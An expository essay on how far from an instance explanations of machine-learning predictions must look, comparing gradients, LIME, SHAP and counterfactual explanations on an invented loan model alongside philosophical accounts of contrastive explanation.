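# Local and counterfactual explanations: how far from the instance an explanation of a prediction must look

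## The question and the loan example

Local and counterfactual explanations are two ways of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the rejection of a person's loan application. A local explanation describes how the model behaves at inputs almost identical to that person's. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the applicant, usually the closest one, for whom the model would have returned a different answer. Other methods compare the applicant with reference data, such as the average of all past applicants, which may be very different. These methods can give different accounts of the same prediction. This raises the question of whether explaining one prediction requires knowing what the model does at other inputs and, if so, how far from the original input they may or must be.

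Explaining a prediction seems to require some knowledge of what the model does with other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider an explanation that repeats the model's output for the case. It depends on the model, is specific to the case and is not made up, but it is useless because the person who asked already had the output. An explanation in terms of the input can hardly add anything unless it relates that output to what the model would return for some other input, even one that differs very slightly. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far from the original input an explanation must look.

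### A model with two inputs

A small invented loan model lets the competing answers meet on the same numbers. It takes in two features, the measured properties of a case: income *a* and debt *d*, both in thousands. From these it computes a score,

f = max(0, a − 50)/5 − d/10 − 1,

and the lender approves the loan when f is at least 0. The expression max(0, a − 50) stands for whichever is larger, 0 or a − 50. Income up to 50 therefore adds nothing to the score, and above 50 every further 5 adds one point. Every 10 of debt takes a point off, and everybody starts from −1.

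The applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 10. Her income term is 0 and her debt term is −1. Adding the constant −1 gives a score of f = −2, so the lender rejects her.

She is the instance, the input whose prediction somebody wants explained. Most classifiers of this kind compute a score and then apply a cut-off. Günther and colleagues set the cut-off at zero and read the label from the sign of the score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In the loan model, it is a line on a chart of income against debt, and a person with an income of 55 and no debt is exactly on it.

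Anyone can read this formula, so we can check each explanation against the model. This is rarely possible with real models. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a neural network that they considered small on three facts about each of a set of law students, and it had 941 weights. Even with a readable formula, explaining a prediction requires inputs other than the applicant's own. Saying that her debt lowered her score by a point compares her with somebody who has no debt.

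A feature attribution is a list of numbers measuring how much each feature counted towards a prediction. For the applicant, it would hold one number for income and one for debt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a model, an instance and a baseline and returns such a list. The baseline is the input, or set of inputs, with which the method compares the instance. Some methods ignore it, but for the others somebody has to choose one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) considers this choice for salary in a loan decision. A word count in a document can go to zero, but a classifier that only handles people with valid salaries cannot handle an applicant with no salary value. The method can only compare her salary with a different valid one, and it is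 unclear which.

### Distance needs a scale

Words like "near", "neighbourhood" and "closest" assume a measure of distance between inputs, and there are many such measures. A woman with an income of 49 and a debt of 7 differs from the applicant by 4 in income and 3 in debt. The Euclidean distance between them, which is the length of a straight line from one point to the other, is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences, is 7. A man with an income of 51 and the same debt as the applicant, 10, is 6 away on either measure, so he is farther from the applicant than the woman is by Euclidean distance but closer by Manhattan distance.

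The choice of units is a bigger problem. The differences of 4 and 3 are comparable only because the lender happens to record both income and debt in thousands. If it recorded debt in single units and income in thousands, the woman's debt would differ from the applicant's by 3,000, and almost any difference in income would be negligible by comparison.

The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the typical spread of that feature in the data. Wachter and colleagues suggest the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. Their distance between two inputs x and x′ is the sum, over all features k, of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k. A large change in a feature that varies widely therefore counts as a small step. Suppose that the MAD among this lender's customers is 20 for income and 5 for debt. A person with an income of 55 and a debt of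 10 is 10/20 = 0.5 away from the applicant, and a person with an income of 45 and a debt of 4 is 6/5 = 1.2 away. Without the scaling, the distances are 10 and 6, so the second person is closer.

This can greatly change an explanation. Wachter and colleagues' network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race. For each of several students, they looked for the closest changed record for which the network would predict exactly the average grade. One student, whose predicted grade was below average, had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared Euclidean distance and no scaling, the closest such record had a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, another measure of spread, the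 closest record for the same student and network had a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

Scaling by spread removes absurdities of this sort, but it does not show which scale is right. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two competing lenders with different training data. Another year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of extra annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two may explain similar rejections differently. They argue that, for someone who has to act on the explanation, it makes sense to measure a change by the money, effort or time it would take. But that varies from person to person, and the lender mostly does not know it.

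*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the chosen distance may not match the measure of similarity that the model uses internally. In the loan example, two people with equal debts and incomes of 30 and 50 are 20 apart, yet the model gives them the same score. If their incomes are 50 and 55, they are only 5 apart, but their scores differ by a full point. Rescaling the income axis cannot fix this, because it changes both gaps by the same factor. According to *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), commonly used measures include the MAD-scaled Manhattan distance, the Euclidean distance and the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features. All three depend on the data or the units, not on the model.

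### Two meanings of "local"

Part of the literature calls an explanation local when it is about one instance rather than the model as a whole. Günther and colleagues use the word this way, counting as local any procedure that takes a model and a point and returns an explanation, even if it also uses the distribution of the data everywhere else. Other authors call an explanation local when it draws only on nearby inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes this precise. It takes all inputs within a radius r of the instance, under a chosen distance, and looks for a simple model, called a surrogate model, that reproduces the complex one on those inputs with low error. The two meanings are easy to confuse. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) introduces local methods as those that explain individual predictions, then within a few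 lines describes how a complex model becomes simple inside a neighbourhood.

Here "local explanation" has the narrower meaning of an explanation that depends only on the model's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the instance. A non-local explanation depends on the model's behaviour outside that neighbourhood.

Even the narrower meaning of "local" is imprecise until someone fixes the radius. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues call "local" a loose term and show why the radius matters. They trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features, drew 2,000 random points from a circle around one instance, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's answers at those points. Then they repeated this with smaller and smaller circles. With the largest circle, the first feature had a positive coefficient in the surrogate, so more of it favoured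 one class. With smaller circles, the coefficient turned negative, the surrogate matched the network better, and the numbers eventually settled. A reader who saw only one of these surrogates, without its radius, could get the sign wrong. This is a realistic worry because, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes, the region over which a local linear model holds is sometimes left unspecified.

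Counterfactual explanations are local in the broad meaning because each is about one instance. Whether they are local in the narrow meaning depends on the model, because the search has no preset radius and moves outwards until the answer changes. Günther and colleagues point out that if the search finds the closest version of the instance that gets a different answer, at some distance D, then every input nearer than D gets the same answer as the instance. The counterfactual falls inside any reasonable neighbourhood if the decision boundary passes close to the instance, but it has to come from outside the neighbourhood if the boundary is far away.

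Bilodeau and colleagues divide feature attributions along the same line, into methods that approximate the model in a small neighbourhood of the instance and methods that also use the model's behaviour on a baseline that may be far from it. The best-known baseline method is SHAP, which averages the model's output over reference data, usually the whole dataset. Users routinely call SHAP local because it explains one prediction at a time. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) examine how local it is in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. Their test model has two features, and its output is −x₂² when x₁ is zero or less and 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero. When x₂ is 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ passes zero. They expected x₁ to receive more weight close to the jump than far from it, but SHAP gave it an attribution of the same size at every distance, as did the tabular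 version of LIME, a surrogate method. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The attribution is misleading as a description of the model's behaviour around the instance, but it may be perfectly right as a comparison with the whole population.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, take the stricter view that a local attribution is wrong if it credits features that the model does not use to score the instance. In their example, the model's output depends on features 1 and 2 when one feature, the switch, is negative, and on features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an instance on the negative side, the formula does not use features 3 and 4. Its Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, can still credit them in proportion to how far their values lie from the average, because the calculation also flips the switch and applies the other formula. The loan model has a similar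 switch at an income of 50, and the applicant is on the side where the income term is off.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from the double meaning of "local". Wachter and colleagues criticise local approximations, simple models that match the original near one input but may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and offer counterfactuals as the alternative. Günther and colleagues argue that local explanations of complex models carry no information, and they include counterfactuals among those explanations. A reader who assumes "local" means the same thing in both papers will find counterfactuals on both sides of the argument. "Counterfactual" is nearly as ambiguous. Bilodeau and colleagues use it for any question about how the output would respond if a feature moved slightly, whether or not the predicted class changes. Here, a counterfactual explanation is always an input that gets a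 different prediction from the original.

There are three positions on how far from the applicant an explanation should look. The first is to stay close to her, because only the model's behaviour at nearly identical inputs shows how it treats her in particular. Gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes, fit this position, as does LIME in its original conception. The second is to cross the decision boundary, because she wants to know why the lender rejected her rather than approved her, and the nearest counterfactual shows an application it would have approved. The third, used in SHAP, is to compare her with distant reference data, because how much her income counted can only be measured against some other income.

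## The case for staying close to the instance

The applicant asked about her own rejection. The argument for a local explanation is that the model's behaviour with very different people is irrelevant to her question, and including it can make the answer wrong. A trend that holds for most applicants may not hold for her, and averaging over all applicants can hide effects that run in opposite directions.

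In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as inputs. For each of 4,512 other compounds, they then measured how the predicted probability would respond to slightly more of each substructure. One substructure, epoxide, tends to make molecules mutagenic, and more of it raised the probability for almost all the epoxide-containing compounds that were not steroids. For almost all the epoxide-containing steroids, the effect was slightly negative. This matched what chemists had reported in 1983, that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxide. Anyone who used the general trend to explain the prediction for a steroid would have blamed the wrong part of the molecule.

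The same authors trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. One has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and the other has larger petals. A single statement about how petal size affects the classification would be wrong for one of them.

Staying close to the instance is also practical. A complex model rarely has a simple description that is accurate everywhere, but it may have one that is accurate near a single case, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore ask only for "local fidelity", meaning the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the instance. They point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall and not at all in a particular case, or the other way round.

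### The gradient

The gradient is the most local explanation possible. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Baehrens and colleagues propose it for classifiers that output a probability. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output, and its size shows how quickly.

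The loan applicant's income of 45 is below the 50 at which income starts to count, so a slightly higher income would not change her score, and the entry for income is 0. Each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.1, so the entry for debt is −0.1. This explanation is exactly right and specific to her; for a person with an income of 55, the entry for income would be 0.2. It is also useful up to a point, because she learns that a raise of 3 would not change her score and that paying off some debt would improve it.

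However, acting on it would not get her the loan. If she clears the whole debt, her score becomes 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, and the lender still rejects her. Debt is the only feature with a non-zero gradient, and hers cannot go any lower. She would need more income, which has a gradient of 0. The gradient is correct, but it doesn't show how far a trend continues or what starts to happen farther from the instance.

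Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the problem with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one in a different class from the other two. The predicted probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, still show which feature matters, though not in which direction. But if the output is flat around the instance, the second derivatives are zero too. For the applicant, the output is flat with respect to income. If the lender disclosed only its decisions, not its scores, the output would also be flat with respect to debt, since everyone very similar to her gets the same rejection.

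One of the earliest papers to propose local explanations already dealt with flat regions by looking outside them. It suggests explaining a smoothed imitation of the classifier and widening the smoothing until it picks up structure from farther away. For future work, it mentions methods based on the distance to the decision boundary.

### Fitting a line to a neighbourhood

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which replaces the gradient's infinitely small neighbourhood with one of finite size. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's outputs, not its internal workings.

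LIME starts by making a large number of altered versions of the instance, typically several thousand. It runs the model on each of them and records the outputs. Then it gives every altered version z a weight according to its distance D from the instance x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The weight is 1 at the instance and falls towards 0 with distance. The width σ, also called the bandwidth, determines how quickly it falls. LIME then fits a linear model g to the outputs of the original model f by minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². An error close to the instance therefore adds more to this sum than an error of the same size far away. LIME caps the number of features to keep g short enough to read, and the coefficients of g are the explanation.

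For a text, the altered versions are copies with randomly chosen words removed, and each coefficient belongs to a word. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94% of the test posts. For one post, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a pattern that could not be seen from the classifier's accuracy.

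In the loan example, we can do a simplified version of LIME by hand. We hold the debt at 10, take equally weighted incomes spread evenly over a range centred on 45, and fit a straight line to the scores. The line's slope is the covariance of income and score divided by the variance of income. For incomes from 25 to 65, that is 8.44/133.3, or about 0.063 points per thousand. The table shows how the slope depends on the range.

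| Incomes sampled | Slope for income (points per thousand) | Error of the fitted line at the applicant's own income |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 to 55 | 0.031 | 0.13 too high |
| 25 to 65 | 0.063 | 0.56 too high |
| 5 to 85 | 0.081 | 1.53 too high |

The model's slope for income is 0 up to 50 and 0.2 above it. A line fitted over any range that extends past 50 has a slope between these two, which is not the model's slope at any income. The wider the range, the worse the line fits the applicant herself. But the narrowest range does not show that income matters at all. Neither the model nor her question determines which row of the table is right. LIME's gradually falling weights remove the hard edges of these ranges, but somebody still has to choose σ.

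### Why no width is best

The problem is not confined to LIME. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods all do the same thing, which they call local function approximation. Each method finds the simple model g that minimises the expected error

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where x₀ is the instance, ξ is a random disturbance applied to it, and ℓ measures how far g is from f at the disturbed input. The methods differ only in the disturbances they use, which amount to a choice of neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error.

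When the disturbance is random noise added to the features, fitting g to the gradients of f gives SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the instance. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. Fitting g to the outputs of f on the same noisy copies gives C-LIME, a variant of LIME. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by numbers between 0 and 1, which covers the straight path from zero to the instance. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, the usual procedure for estimating SHAP values, switch features off completely. Han and colleagues call all of these neighbourhoods local, but setting the applicant's income to zero moves her by 45. Only the methods that add small noise are local in the narrower sense.

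The choice affects the numbers even for a linear model. The methods that add noise return the model's weights, while the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the applicant's debt, the weight is −0.1 and the product is −1. Both are correct, since she loses 0.1 points per thousand of debt and one point in total compared with having no debt.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the permitted kind can achieve over all inputs. Then for every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least d. This follows from the definition of d, since every simple model is wrong by at least d at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. The flat line fitted to incomes from 40 to 50 is perfect there, but it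 is 3 points off at an income of 65. A local explanation can still be good, but the best explanation of a prediction is undefined until somebody specifies the neighbourhood.

Testing the explanations does not settle the choice either, because whoever designs the test also chooses a neighbourhood, and that choice largely decides which method does best. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, the methods that switch features off or scale them down did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

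### How local the standard tools are

Anyone who wants a local explanation also has to check that the software provides one. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' two-feature example, the tabular version of LIME, which handles data in rows and columns, gave the first feature the same attribution no matter how far away the jump in the output was. Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of the default settings in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) accounts for this result.

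By default, tabular LIME divides each feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of people. To make an altered version of the instance, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from within it. It measures distance by counting how many of the d features fall in a different bin from the instance's. If that number is m, the altered version's weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is the width and the default is ν² = 0.75d. An invented person who differs from the applicant in every bin therefore has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for someone who matches her in every bin.

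Suppose the lender's customers have incomes spread evenly from 10 to 90. The bins are then 10–30, 30–50, 50–70 and 70–90, and income adds an average of 0, 0, 2 and 6 to the score in them, respectively. The applicant is in the 30–50 bin. For a score that is a sum of separate terms for each feature, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives the average in her bin minus the average over the other three, which is 0 − 8/3, or about −2.7. The width ν cancels out, so reducing it would not change the result. LIME would report that an income between 30 and 50 lowers her score substantially, and it would give the same number for incomes of 31 and 49. This is reasonable as a comparison with the lender's other customers, but it is wrong as a description of the model's behaviour around her, since the gradient for income is 0. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that sorting values into bins loses the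 obvious link between LIME and the gradient.

For models whose features interact, the width does matter. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data. The coefficients were near zero at the smallest widths and stabilized at large ones, and one changed sign in between. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and are satisfied with the default. Large widths make the coefficients more stable, but they also take LIME further from the local explanation it is named for.

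With images, LIME can sample too far from the instance. It switches patches of the picture on and off, and according to *GLIME* (2023), most of its random samples lack about half of the patches. These samples are so far from the original that their weights are tiny, so the fit depends mainly on a penalty term that pulls all the coefficients towards zero. LIME also tends to miss the samples close to the instance, which should matter most.

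Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a local version of SHAP. SHAP works with the model's average output when some features keep the instance's values and reference cases supply the rest. Ordinary SHAP counts all reference cases equally. Neighbourhood SHAP uses a weighted average instead:

Σᵢ dᵢ f(x_S, xᵢ*) / Σᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ = exp(−D(x, xᵢ*)² / σ²).

Here x_S are the values the instance keeps, and xᵢ* are the values reference case i supplies. D is the distance between the supplied values and the instance's own, so reference cases that resemble the instance count for more.

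The attributions add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average output in its neighbourhood. As σ grows without limit, the weights even out and the result is ordinary SHAP. As σ shrinks to zero, the neighbourhood average approaches the instance's own output, so the difference goes to zero and so does every attribution. The gradient avoids this because it divides the change in output by the change in input. An attribution that compares the instance with others does not do this division, so it needs instances that are at least somewhat different from the one being explained.

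With a hard cut-off instead of the gradual weights, the applicant's attribution for income is 0 if the neighbourhood covers incomes from 40 to 50, −0.56 if it covers 25 to 65, and −2 if it covers all the customers, from 10 to 90. The last two are negative because her income adds less to the score than the average income in those wider groups does. This is consistent with the positive slopes in the table, since more income never lowers a score.

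On the two-feature example, Neighbourhood SHAP gave the first feature less weight the farther the instance was from the jump, as its designers had hoped. A straight line fitted close to the instance did worse, because even a close neighbourhood can include an abrupt change in the model. The second feature lowers the output on one side of the jump and raises it on the other. When the instance was on the lowering side but within 0.4 of the jump, the neighbourhood extended across the jump and the fitted line showed the feature raising the output.

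Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also explained a model of daily bike rentals. On one very warm day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one. Across all days in the data, rentals rise with temperature (correlation 0.47), but among days about as warm as this one, the correlation is −0.08. That is close to zero, so it is weak evidence that heat puts cyclists off. It is better evidence that the overall trend does not hold on such days, which is what defenders of local explanations want to show.

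### What the user has to know

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that a local approximation can mislead the person who receives it. They describe a trade-off between the approximation's simplicity, its accuracy, and the size of the domain in which it holds. A simple and accurate description may hold only for a tiny domain, and extending it makes it more complicated or less accurate. The gradient is the extreme case, with a domain of size zero. They compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can safely use for everyday work because they know it fails at very large and very small scales.

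Their example, which they take from the computer scientist Tim Miller, is about identifying an insect. Somebody believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If he learns it has only three wings, he still believes it is a bee, presumably one that has lost a wing. If it has two wings, he may decide it is a fly. A local explanation based on the loss of one wing would imply that wings do not matter to him, but the loss of two can change his mind. He would also accept that the creature is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of the wings depends on the legs. A linear explanation cannot represent this because it gives legs and wings separate weights.

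The applicant is in the same position. The weight of 0 for income is accurate only for incomes up to 50, and above that, income raises the score quickly. If the lender tells her only that the weight is 0, she will probably conclude that the lender does not care about income. A data scientist might know to ask which incomes the weight applies to, but the applicant has no reason to suspect that it is limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local approximations can be very useful to experts who know their limits, but doubt that such approximations are reliable for people outside the field.

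Defenders of local explanations can answer that this is an argument for better labelling. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask that people who receive an approximation also learn its domain and why it was chosen. In the applicant's case, "income makes no difference between 0 and 50" would be short, true and hard to misread. For a real model, the lender would have to find such a range by testing, and with many features the region might have no simple description. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, but they suggest another label: LIME can estimate how well its line fits the samples and show the user the result. This would have exposed the poor fits in the lower rows of the table, but not the problem with the first row, where the fit is perfect over a small range.

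According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a local explanation is informative only if the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable near the instance.

Another reply is to report several widths instead of defending one. Poyiadzi and colleagues, whose surrogate changed sign as its radius shrank, recommend that users examine a range of radii. If two surrogates are equally simple and accurate, they prefer the one that covers a larger region, and they doubt that an accurate surrogate for a very small region would be much use. To separate real changes from sampling noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh random sample of 200 points. The sign still changed, and average accuracy fell as the radius grew. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also suggest plotting Neighbourhood SHAP over a range of widths. This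 takes little extra computation, because the same model outputs serve for every width and only the weights change. The approach works less well with sparse data, where small neighbourhoods give erratic results, and with many features, where distances become less meaningful.

Reporting several widths answers the complaint that any single width is arbitrary. In the loan example, the slope for income starts at 0 and rises as the range widens, so the applicant can see that income begins to matter somewhere above her own. But she learns this only from fits that include people with incomes over 50, outside the neighbourhood where the model is flat. A defender who offers her the whole series is no longer claiming that behaviour farther away is irrelevant to her case. The series also does not show the income at which the lender would approve her, because every range is centred on her and none of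 the slopes depends on where the approval line is. Some surrogate methods therefore sample around the decision boundary instead of around the instance.

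## The case for crossing the decision boundary

The lender rejects everyone who closely resembles the applicant. If she is asking why it rejected her rather than approved her, the model's decisions about those people cannot tell her, because none of them gets the loan. Some approved case has to come into the answer. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Someone who asks "why P?" wants to know why P happened rather than some alternative, Q.
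2. To answer, one has to cite a difference between the actual case and a case in which Q holds.
3. If P and Q are two answers of a classifier, every case in which Q holds is across the decision boundary.
4. An explanation of a classifier's answer must therefore draw on the model's behaviour at least as far away as the boundary.

A separate claim is that the comparison case should be as similar as possible to the actual one, which would keep the explanation from going much past the decision boundary. Philosophers disagree about nearly all of these ideas, most of which they developed for events such as fires and famines.

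### Whether every why-question has a contrast

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of its four main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. Whether an answer is good depends on that contrast. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is equally a reason to do either.

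According to *Explanation and determination* (2011), it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts. The argument above requires that all of them do, but not everyone agrees. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber recognise a plain question, which asks only why something has a certain property. People typically ask it out of curiosity, and the answer is an unbroken chain of causes.

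In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis also distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. He holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, the whole network of causes that led to it. He argues that we can explain a chance event in this way, but not why it occurred rather than another outcome, because the history would have been the same either way.

The sum that gave the applicant a score of −2, below the cut-off, is a plain explanation of the loan model's decision. It traces every step and mentions no approved applicant. An auditor who wants to see how the lender reached its decision might ask for this. The applicant had hoped for a loan, and Van Bouwel and Weber think people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The premise about contrasts is therefore plausible for her question, but not for every question about a prediction.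 Lewis's difficulty with chance does not arise in her case, because the model always gives the same answer for the same input, so anyone who gets a different decision must differ from her in income or debt.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that the contrast adds anything. He thinks explaining why P happened rather than Q amounts to explaining two plain facts, that P happened and that Q did not. Lipton (1993), in *Making a Difference*, rejects a related proposal, which is to explain the event by itself and then point out that it ruled out the alternative. In his example, Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does well and Christie doesn't. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. If we ignored the contrast, we would have to treat both questions alike.

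However, this reply works because Johnson had several rivals. The loan model has only two outputs, so "rejected rather than approved" just means "rejected rather than not rejected". Miller, following Lipton, points out that answering "Why P rather than not P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P. Ruben's doubt is therefore hard to dismiss for a classifier with two classes. Naming the contrast establishes that some approved case is relevant, but the explainer needs something else to choose one from the countless approved cases.

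### What the difference has to be

The premise that an answer must cite a difference comes from Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why P happened rather than Q, his "difference condition" requires a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the case where Q did not happen. For a classifier, the corresponding event must be absent from the comparison case. *In Memoriam Peter Lipton* traces the condition to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To find a cause, Mill advised comparing a case where the effect occurs with one where it does not, when the two are alike in every other relevant way except one.

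Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule. As Lipton reads it, an explanation should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lewis's example is why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. His answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy does not explain the choice, because it would equally have been part of the history of a visit to any of the others. Lipton objects that the rule is too permissive. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne.

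The two rules disagree about the applicant's debt. Someone with an income of 60 and the same debt of 10 would score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, just enough for approval. The applicant's debt helped cause her rejection and could not have helped cause an approval, so it passes Lewis's rule as Lipton states it. It fails Lipton's condition because the approved person has the same debt and differs only in income. A feature attribution that assigns −1 point to her debt and a counterfactual that leaves the debt unchanged disagree in much the same way, though both are arithmetically correct.

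One can also explain the rejection without citing any difference. "The lender rejects everybody with an income of 50 or less" is true of the model, and together with the applicant's income it guarantees her rejection. This follows the older deductive-nomological pattern of explanation, in which a general law and particular facts logically imply the event. Finding the rule requires knowing how the model treats incomes well below and slightly above hers, but the rule covers only rejected applicants. So if this is a good explanation, an explanation doesn't have to cross the boundary.

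Lipton replies that such an explanation often fails to identify what needs to change. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of conditions that guarantee the smoke will include many that also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might only stop the car. Someone fixing it needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. The rule about incomes is better than that list because it identifies the right feature, but it doesn't show the applicant how much more income she needs. With an income of 52, she would no longer fall under the rule but would still score −1.6.

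### Why the nearest approved case

Someone with an income of 100 and no debt would get the loan easily. Comparing the applicant with that person would supply the required difference but would not help much, because the two differ in both features and by far more than the decision requires. In a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton says that a contrastive question is sensible only if the actual case and the contrast have largely similar histories, "against which the differences stand out".

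His later paper gives a reason. Lipton argues that Mill's method ideally compares a case with itself. To find out why Smith has a disease, investigators would observe Smith himself in "nearby possible worlds" where he is healthy. They can't, so they find a healthy person who resembles him. A classifier removes this obstacle, because anyone with access to the lender's model can enter the applicant's own record with a different income and see the resulting prediction.

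Even so, "what would have been different if she had been approved?" has no single answer. Lipton notes that questions like this, which require reasoning backwards from a changed outcome to its causes, are much vaguer than questions that require reasoning forwards. A specific comparison makes them more definite, because whatever the two cases share stays fixed. If the applicant asks why the lender rejected her but approved a colleague with the same debt, the answer must be about income. If she asks why it rejected her this year after approving her last year, when her income was 62 and her debt was 10, the answer is that her income has fallen by 17. Both comparisons cross the boundary, but neither is with the nearest possible case on the other side.

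When she names no comparison, a measure of distance can keep things fixed instead. The idea comes from the theory of counterfactual statements that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed separately in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Their theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On Stalnaker's version, "if A had been true, C would have been true" is true when C holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which A holds. If inputs replace worlds and distance between inputs replaces similarity, "if she had been approved" points to the closest approved input.

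Lipton and Lewis disagree about what to keep fixed when reasoning backwards. Lewis would normally keep the past and suppose that a law of nature had been broken at the last moment, whereas Lipton keeps the laws and changes the past. In the loan example, Lewis's approach would keep the applicant's record and change the rule, perhaps by lowering the cut-off to −2. Counterfactual explanations follow Lipton's approach instead, holding the model fixed and changing the applicant. This is a decision about what to explain and does not follow from the word "closest".

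Every change between the applicant and the nearest approved input is necessary. Undoing any of them, even partly, gives an input closer to the applicant, and by definition the lender rejects all closer inputs. The nearest approved input must also be on the decision boundary, or just past it if the boundary counts as a rejection, so the explanation looks only as far from the applicant as it must to show a different decision.

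For the applicant, this input is easy to work out. Nobody with an income of 50 or less gets the loan. Above 50, the lender approves when (a − 50)/5 is at least d/10 + 1, which simplifies to

a ≥ 55 + d/2.

With her debt of 10, she needs an income of 60. Each thousand of debt she pays off lowers the required income by only half a thousand. If distance is the sum of the changes in thousands, the nearest approval is therefore an income of 60 with the debt unchanged, at a distance of 15. By straight-line distance, it is an income of 57 and a debt of 4, at a distance of √(12² + 6²), or about 13.4. If she made only one of those two changes, she would still be rejected, with a score of −0.6 or −1.4.

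The gradient gave income no weight, which is right only for incomes up to 50. Both counterfactuals require a higher income, and the one found with the first distance changes nothing else. She can learn only from the counterfactuals that her income is keeping her from getting the loan.

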